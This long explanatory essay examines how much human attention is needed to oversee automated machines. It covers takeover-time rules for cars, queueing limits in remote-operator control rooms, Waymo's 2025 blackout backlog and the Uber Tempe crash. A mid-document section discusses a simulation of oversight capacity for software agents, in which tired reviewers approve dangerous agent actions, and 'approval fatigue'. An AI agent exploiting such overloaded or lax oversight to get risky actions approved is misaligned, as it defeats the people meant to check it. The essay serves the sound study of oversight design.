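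The same equation applies in the warehouse. Suppose the pallet vehicle recognises people 6 metres ahead and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so that its load doesn't slide off. Its usual speed of 2 metres per second is just acceptable if a worker beside the emergency button presses it within 2 seconds. With a remote supervisor who takes 5 seconds, the limit is 1.1 metres per second. If the supervisor is busy with another vehicle and takes 30 seconds, the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second, and a forklift truck with a driver would probably be a better choice.

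### A minimum of ten seconds

Regulation 157 also sets a minimum time for a driver to respond. It has been in force since January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. When the car approaches the limits of its abilities, it issues a transition demand, which signals the driver to take over with a visual warning plus a sound or vibration. The warning must become more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

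At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, more than twice the distance at which the regulation requires it to recognise an obstacle. A transition demand is therefore useless against a stopped lorry that has just come into view. It suits problems the car can detect in advance or handle for a while, such as the end of the motorway or worsening weather. For events known in advance, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody takes over. If the car stays at 130 km/h for the 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs about 520 metres to stop.

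Ten seconds is in the middle of the range that researchers recommend, but by the log-normal estimate above, about one in 100 of the older drivers who had been reading would not have made a first input by then. This is acceptable because the car stops, rather than crashing, if the driver responds too late. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, and the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer place.

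The regulation also says that if the driver takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also take control by actively steering, or by braking or accelerating while they hold the wheel. Attention is a better sign of readiness to drive than a hand on the wheel, but a camera that tracks the driver's eyes can't show whether they understand why they need to take over.

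Between demands, the car must check that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, from the last 30 seconds. If it can't confirm this, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could travel for about 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, or almost 2 kilometres at top speed. The car must be able to drive safely on its own throughout this time.

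The 10-second minimum appears in the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the minimum. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a British proposal from May 2026 that would, among other things, require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authorities.

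Newer rules for automated driving may rely less on fixed numbers. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft global technical regulation requires that a car's driving behaviour not cause a collision but sets no quantitative performance requirements. In a separate notice, the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July for a new regulation on approving automated driving systems. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object. General requirements can accommodate drivers and situations that a single number does not fit, but they are harder to check, because an inspector can measure 10 seconds with a stopwatch but needs evidence about how real drivers behave to judge what counts as "enough time".

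### Minutes in the control room

Nuclear engineers use response times to decide whether a person should have the task at all. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 2019) gives methods for identifying, calculating and validating the time requirements of manual actions in accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. The society reaffirmed this edition in October 2024, according to one of its charts.

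ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) explains the principle more directly than the edition that replaced it. A design had to meet certain time requirements before a plant's safety analysis could assume that an operator would take a given action. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the 1994 criteria helped engineers determine whether an operator could perform an action or an automatic system had to do it. They also showed when a design change would make automation unnecessary.

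In an invented example, a cooling tank would run dry 12 minutes after an alarm, but the criteria require designers to allow 20 minutes for the operator's task. The designers can automate the task or fit a tank that lasts 20 minutes, but they may not assume an unusually quick operator. GlobalSpec notes that the intervals in the earlier edition were minimum values that the plant's design had to provide, not a basis for setting operator times in procedures or training. The designers therefore can't fit a smaller tank because an operator finished in 8 minutes during a drill.

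This approach is stricter than timing a few supervisors and setting the machine's speed accordingly. It suits plants where large volumes of water already slow events down and a bigger tank is affordable. A carmaker's only equivalents of a bigger tank are a longer sensor range and a lower speed. But the order of the decisions would suit any dangerous machine, since the designer has to show that a person would have time to act before relying on one.

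The time available can also change after a plant has opened. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls for a human factors review when a potentially safety-significant modification, such as replacing automatic actions with manual ones, affects the timing or workload of staff tasks. A software update that raises a pallet vehicle's speed or shortens its recognition distance would deserve the same review, even if the emergency button is unchanged.

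Oil refineries and chemical plants generally work out how long the operator has to respond to each alarm. Under the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for managing alarms, an alarm should indicate a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Plant staff record what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have. That time may be seconds for a compressor and hours for a storage tank, so plants have no single figure like the 10-second rule for cars.

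For example, if the level in a vessel rises by 2 percentage points a minute and the alarm sounds at 80%, the vessel overflows 10 minutes later. If the valve takes a minute to close, the operator has 9 minutes to respond. If trials show that slow but competent operators need 12, the engineers can lower the alarm threshold to 74%, slow the inflow or install an automatic shut-off. Lowering the threshold costs almost nothing, but the alarm will sound more often when nothing is wrong. 12 minutes is enough only if the operator isn't already dealing with another alarm.

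## How much attention a workforce can supply

An alarm that arrives while the operator is busy with another has to wait, and the wait adds to the intervention time. For a pallet vehicle whose remote supervisor needs 5 seconds to intervene, a 20-second wait lowers the speed limit from 1.1 to about 0.24 metres per second. A company that sets a machine's speed from trials with one attentive person and one machine will therefore set it too high for a control room that serves a fleet.

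### Utilisation and waiting time

Utilisation is the share of a workforce's oversight capacity in use:

utilisation = arrival rate × handling time ÷ number of operators

Suppose ten operators look after a fleet of warehouse vehicles, and each request takes one of them 30 seconds. Together they can handle 20 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, utilisation is 8 × 0.5 ÷ 10, or 40%.

If requests came at perfectly even intervals and all took the same time, no request would have to wait unless utilisation exceeded 100%. Real requests bunch together. Several vehicles may call within a few seconds and then none for half a minute, and operators cannot save that idle time for the next bunch. At 40% utilisation, enough operators are free to handle a bunch at once, but at 95% a new bunch usually arrives before the last one has been cleared.

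The Erlang C formula, which engineers first used to plan telephone exchanges, gives the average wait. It assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, and that handling times vary widely around their average. For the ten operators, it gives these results:

| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Average wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | under 0.1 s |
| 16 | 80% | 6 s |
| 18 | 90% | 20 s |
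| 19 | 95% | 50 s |
| 19.8 | 99% | nearly 5 min |

Going from 18 to 19 requests a minute adds 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. Close to full capacity, the wait is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − utilisation), so halving the spare capacity roughly doubles the wait. At 100% utilisation and above, the average wait never stabilises, and the queue grows for as long as requests exceed capacity.

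The ten operators do this well only because they share one queue. If each had a separate group of vehicles, a request at 80% utilisation would wait 2 minutes on average instead of 6 seconds, because one operator could be overloaded while a colleague sat idle. With a shared queue, however, operators keep meeting vehicles they know nothing about and need time to understand each situation. Very low utilisation is expensive, and people with little to do lose vigilance.

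### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have approached the same limit by asking how long a robot can do without its operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as the time before an unattended robot's performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time an operator spends on the robot each time it needs attention. The number of robots one person can run, which they call fan-out, is then

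fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort

A robot that needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for four and a half minutes has a fan-out of 10. An ordinary car has a fan-out of about 1, because its driver must attend to it almost constantly.

A fan-out of 10 takes up all of the operator's time, because each robot needs 30 seconds of help in every five minutes. When two robots need help at once, one has to wait. Ten is therefore an upper limit, and a sensible employer would assign fewer.

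Estimates of neglect time, the time a robot can work without attention, also tend to be optimistic. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than those in actual use, because people redirected the robot before it reached dead ends and gave it short, easy goals when they did not trust it with harder ones. A supplier's figure for how long its robot can run alone may therefore be a poor guide to how many of them a cautious person can manage.

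Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect choosing and recalling to take longer as the group grows. Beyond some number, an extra robot adds nothing to the work done, and may reduce it if the robot still needs attention.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, and other researchers refined the estimate by adding the time robots spend waiting for the operator. A robot may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, decisions have piled up, or the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If such waits add 30 seconds to each 30-second interaction in the example, the estimate drops from 10 robots to 5 or 6. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots, and their results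 suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. That agrees with the queueing calculation, though a simulation is modest evidence of how people perform.

Olsen and Goodrich also note that slowing a robot lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next point where it needs instructions. At half speed, the robot in the example could work alone for nine minutes, and its fan-out would rise to 19. Nineteen robots at half speed cover slightly less ground than ten at full speed, so slowing the robots to add more of them does not get more work done. But if the employer slows the robots and keeps only ten, the operator's utilisation falls from 100% to about 53%. Slower machines give a supervisor more time for each intervention and need fewer interventions per hour, provided that their problems arise from distance covered rather than time passing.

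### A surge of requests

Suppose a problem across the whole warehouse fleet raises requests from 8 to 60 a minute for 20 minutes. The ten operators handle 400 of the 1,200 requests that arrive, so 800 are waiting when the surge ends. New requests still arrive at 8 a minute, which leaves the operators able to clear only 12 of the waiting requests a minute. The backlog therefore takes about 67 minutes to clear, more than three times as long as the surge. If the operators take requests in order, the last vehicle to call during the surge waits 40 minutes.

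Average utilisation over that whole day is still only 44%, so a manager who looked at the daily figure would conclude that the control room was overstaffed.

If managers act early and bring the rate back to 8 a minute after 5 minutes, only 200 requests are waiting, the backlog clears in about 17 minutes and the longest wait is 10 minutes. Without such action, the company would need 30 operators to avoid a backlog, and 20 of them would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

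The example assumes a very large fleet. In a small one, the surge would weaken as more vehicles waited, because a waiting vehicle usually makes no new requests. The drop in requests would be a bad sign, since it would mean most of the fleet had stopped.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car might also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many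 requests came at once that a backlog formed.

Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a more exact timeline in January. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. The cars wait for an answer before they proceed, so some stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

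Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulators' definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, a figure that appears to count stops rather than cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA puts the number at 63 or more, while a Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders two.

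A stop of even a few minutes can seriously affect people behind the car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a third obstructed crews at the burning substation itself. Immobilised cars also delayed public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

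Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The blackout had overloaded both the staff who responded to the cars and those who responded to the fire brigade, so neither group could cover for the other. The dispatchers also had less time to spare than usual, because the city's emergency number received about 40% more calls than on an average day.

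SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A backlog that outlasts its surge would produce this pattern, although people may also have reported some incidents late.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble. The warehouse example supports acting quickly, since every minute of surge there creates more than three minutes of later work.

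### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

The clearest public figures on Waymo's staffing came two months later in its *Advice, not control* (2026), which reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. The agents answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching the cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter of 17 February that an interaction typically lasts only seconds.

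How busy agents are depends on how often the cars request help, as well as on the ratio of cars to agents. If each of the 43 cars needed 30 seconds of help once a day, the agent's utilisation would be about 1.5%, but it would be 215% if each needed that help every ten minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request help. An outsider therefore cannot work out how close any of these services is to saturation on a normal day.

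The public figures also do not explain the backlog in San Francisco. Seventy agents who took 30 seconds per request could answer 140 a minute. Even if the cars had made all 7,000 crossings in a single hour and asked for confirmation every time, they would have sent only 117 requests a minute. Either far fewer agents were available for this kind of request, each one took much longer than usual, or the cars sent many requests unrelated to crossing a dark signal. Some agents would have been serving other cities, and Waymo matches each request with someone who holds the right certificate. A crowded junction without working lights is also harder to judge than an ordinary one.

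How a company ranks and assigns requests may matter as much as how many agents it has. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith speculates that doing this poorly could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If car A stands in front of car B, an agent who answers B first wastes the effort. A first-come, first-served queue doesn't account for which car is blocking which, and an agent who sees one car at a time may not notice.

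At a hearing of the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. KQED reports that they could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. Chinmay Jain, a product director, said that Waymo analyses demand for remote help in detail and adjusts the supply of agents to match. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that the company's support was adequate for daily operations but not for a disaster.

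Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they request fewer confirmations. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. The company also gave the people who answer its emergency hotline more training and set up a system for ranking urgent problems. These are sensible measures for the next power cut, but the hotline had already failed in June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and it took a text message from the mayor to get the problem addressed. That failure makes it harder to regard the events of December as wholly new.

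### Planning for failures with a common cause

Waymo sets its staffing levels by tracking requests by city and time of day and combining them with projected trips and mileage, according to its letter to Markey. This works well as long as cars need help for unrelated reasons, because unrelated requests largely even out. With an average of 8 independent requests a minute, the ten warehouse operators would practically never receive 60 in one minute, and would receive more than 20 only about once a week, after which they would soon catch up.

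A blackout breaks the assumption that vehicles call for help independently, since it gives hundreds of them the same reason to call. A heavy snowfall, a faulty map or a bad software update could do the same. Past averages are then almost useless for predicting the peak, however much data the planner has, unless the data include such an event. A larger fleet makes the problem worse. Its unrelated requests arrive more evenly, which encourages a company to employ fewer people per vehicle, so each person has more vehicles to answer when they all call together.

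One partial remedy is to base the number of operators on the probability that demand will exceed capacity, instead of on the average load. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) does this for centres that remotely assist driverless vehicles. In its model, each vehicle that drops out of autonomous operation creates a batch of jobs. Because each batch comes from a single vehicle, a planner preparing for a city-wide failure would also have to estimate how many vehicles might need help at once, probably from scenarios and exercises rather than records of ordinary days.

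Extra staff can help, and Cummings has called for backup remote operations in case of catastrophic failure. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman also want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA similarly asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in joint exercises with the city. Waymo can move work between its four control centres, which protects it against the loss of a building but not against a surge that exceeds the capacity of all four.

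Reducing the number of requests is often cheaper. Because the requests share a cause, one human decision can sometimes answer many of them, as when a Waymo employee marks a region as blacked out. But a wrong regional setting affects every car in the region instead of just one, so such a decision should take more than 30 seconds and probably involve a second person.

A company can also put fewer machines to work when its people are busy. The robotaxi company Zoox said in its letter to Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time. If necessary, it will reduce the number of robotaxis on offer, call in more staff or move work to another centre. This limits the size of the active fleet according to the human attention available, in line with the argument about pace. The letter does not give the utilisation level at which Zoox acts. Judging by the waiting times for the ten operators,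 Zoox would have some room to react if it acted at 80%, but 95% would be too late.

The remaining protection is to design machines that can stay safe when no one responds to them. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires its trucks to do this, for instance by pulling off the motorway if no specialist responds to a request. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the machine stops, as the incident with the ambulance crew in San Francisco showed.

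### When more questions make oversight worse

The cars in San Francisco kept waiting when their overseers fell behind. People under pressure can also clear a queue by paying less attention to each case, which keeps delays short but makes their decisions worse.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this effect for software agents that edit files or run commands. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer, whom Turan simulates. Turan used 125 actions, many chosen to be difficult, and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, its chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity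 of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

If the guard sends too few actions to the reviewer, dangerous ones run automatically. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones by mistake. With a capacity of 25, the best result came from sending 64% of actions for review, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the best result came from sending 72%, which let 22% through, compared with 39% when it sent everything.

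This result comes from a simulation, and Turan states that it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire as their work accumulates. The simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas a real one can take a break or hand over to a colleague, and nobody has fitted the curve to actual people. The percentages should therefore not guide the design of a control room. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives a reason to doubt that adding another approval step always makes a machine safer.

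Waymo's confirmation rule shows how such a step can outlive its usefulness. When the fleet was small, asking an agent about an occasional dark signal took little attention and might have caught a mistake. With hundreds of cars in a blackout, the same question used up attention that other cars needed more urgently. But removing a confirmation also removes a check, so the company should first establish how often the agents' answers changed what the car did. The question was wasting attention if the answers almost never made a difference, but if they sometimes prevented a dangerous crossing, the company needs more agents or fewer cars.

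Oversight capacity has to mean the number of cases people can judge properly, because they can close a case quickly and still get it wrong. For example, Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The office does not suggest that the worker was overworked, but asks whether they had a US driving licence and an up-to-date picture of the road.

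A company should take the handling time in the utilisation formula from trials that establish how long a careful judgement takes. Suppose the ten warehouse operators receive 18 requests a minute and, under pressure, begin to approve each one in 5 seconds instead of 30. Their recorded utilisation falls from 90% to 15%, and the queue disappears. The control room appears to have recovered, although nobody is checking the requests. Those figures would not show the "oversight saturation" described in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. A sudden fall in the recorded handling time should therefore worry a manager as much as a growing queue.

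## How systems come to run with nobody watching, and what has happened

When an operator approves every request in 5 seconds, the vehicles are in unmonitored autonomy, because no person is effectively following what they do. This is so even though the operator is still at the desk and the fleet is still supervised on the organisation chart. Companies seldom decide to run a dangerous machine this way. It happens through small changes that seem reasonable at the time, usually starting with a machine that works well.

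### How a good machine loses its overseers

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge traced the problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also watch the automatic equipment and take over when it fails.

Attention usually fades first. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, including Mackworth's from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that it is humanly impossible to keep watching for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms have to do it, but somebody must then notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without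 taking them in.

A more reliable machine makes the problem worse, because people are poorer at detecting failures in equipment that rarely fails. Researchers call the resulting failure to look at the evidence automation complacency. Automation bias is a related tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and it can affect supervisors who do look at the evidence. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives examples of drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

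Managers often cut staffing when supervisors rarely need to intervene. If a supervisor has watched six pallet vehicles for a year and intervened twice, a manager may well give them twelve vehicles, or some paperwork to do between interventions. But a supervisor who had stopped looking would also have few interventions on record, so the record doesn't show that the vehicles rarely fail unless the supervisor would have noticed the failures.

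When a hazard is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, and operators learn to discount them. Suppose that for every check a vehicle's software makes with a person in its path, it makes 10,000 with the path clear. If it raises an alarm in 99% of the checks with a person and 1% of those without, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one, so it is reasonable for an operator to discount them. For even half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

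People also disregard alarms that are correct. In February 2024, a Ford using its hands-free driving system hit a stopped car in San Antonio and killed the other driver. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that in the half-minute before the crash, the Ford twice alerted its driver to watch the road, but he did nothing to avoid the stopped car.

Manual skill fades more slowly, and nobody may notice until an emergency. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner. The expert also takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

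An operator called in by an alarm also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them manually, and that their successors would never learn those skills. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

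Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the operators can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant.

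Software agents seem to have a similar effect on the people who oversee them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to match what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, because developers commonly train agents on human feedback, which may come from people who have stopped checking. It recommends rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. This is a position paper, and its evidence comes mostly from desk work, where a reviewer can at least reread something before approving it.

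### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

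| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and starts a one-second delay |
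| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, but the software took more than 4 seconds to recognise that she was in danger. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move along the next lane like traffic. The designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

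Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes very abruptly, the software held back for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave her no signal that the delay had begun.

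If the permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the software would apply it. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 30 km/h. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the actual impact speed would have been higher, but the woman would also have had slightly longer to get clear.

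The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three.

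That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The alarm gave the operator 0.2 seconds, far less than any driver needs to take over.

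The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB considered her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and faulted Uber for not recognising that risk or acting effectively against it.

When she began training, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, but the driver had to look away from the road to use it. She also no longer had a colleague beside her who might have spotted a hazard or objected to her using the phone.

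Uber filmed its operators and could have discovered the problem from the recordings, but supervisors rarely watched them, usually only after somebody reported an infraction. Even these infrequent checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The operator in the Tempe crash had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed that operator's recordings.

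The Uber division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no background in safety. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and lowered the speed limit from 72 km/h to 40. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

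### Watching the road and still hitting the object

Looking where the machine is going may not be enough for a supervisor, although the Tempe crash could suggest that it is. One reason to doubt it comes from an experiment for which Volvo had already collected the data when the crash happened. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track studies with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later examined two of those studies, which involved 76 of the drivers, in more detail.

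The 76 drivers each supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped to imitate highly reliable automation. All the drivers had received instructions on the system's limits and knew that they might have to steer or brake for an object in the lane, and 60 of them had classroom training. The car displayed a reminder if they looked away too often or for too long. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

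After half an hour, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The object had been briefly visible from much farther away, but the driver now had about 3 seconds to avoid it. The automation did not brake or warn the driver.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change how they responded. Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object, although they had been told otherwise.

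These drivers were looking at the threat but had the wrong expectations of the machine. Half an hour of flawless driving apparently persuaded them more than the instructions did. Trust may explain less of the result than it seems to, because the researchers asked about it after the event, when a driver who had just crashed might want a reason. The drivers may also have felt safer on a test track, with two staff members in the back, than they would on a public road. But 55 people avoided the object, so 3 seconds was enough for most, and it is hard to blame laziness for the rest failing.

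*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a driving simulator to compare people driving by hand with people supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed. The supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and left less time before a collision. Most of the manual drivers anticipated hazards, and they were already using their hands and feet when one appeared.

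### Tesla's Autopilot and the question of driver monitoring

Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering within a lane and controlling speed, brought the same problem to about 2 million cars in the United States. It is a "level 2" system, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and published its conclusions in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

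NHTSA set aside 489 of the crashes because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering. Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

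These are counts of reported crashes without the distance driven, so they don't show whether Autopilot makes a crash more or less likely. They do show a pattern in how crashes happened. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did enough of the driving to make drivers confident in it but did too little to make sure they paid attention. It called this mismatch a "critical safety gap" that led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Autopilot was also easier to switch on than other makers' systems and exercised more control over the car.

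In December 2023, Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer when the system was on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) covers a September letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi to the US transportation secretary. The letter cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's driver-monitoring safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. The videos suggest that some drivers can sleep without the car stopping them, but they can't show how common this is because people choose what to post.

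In March 2026, NHTSA also intensified an inquiry into 3.2 million cars with Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which likewise requires constant supervision. The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the agency was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions, in which the cameras had not detected hazards and the software had not alerted drivers quickly. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

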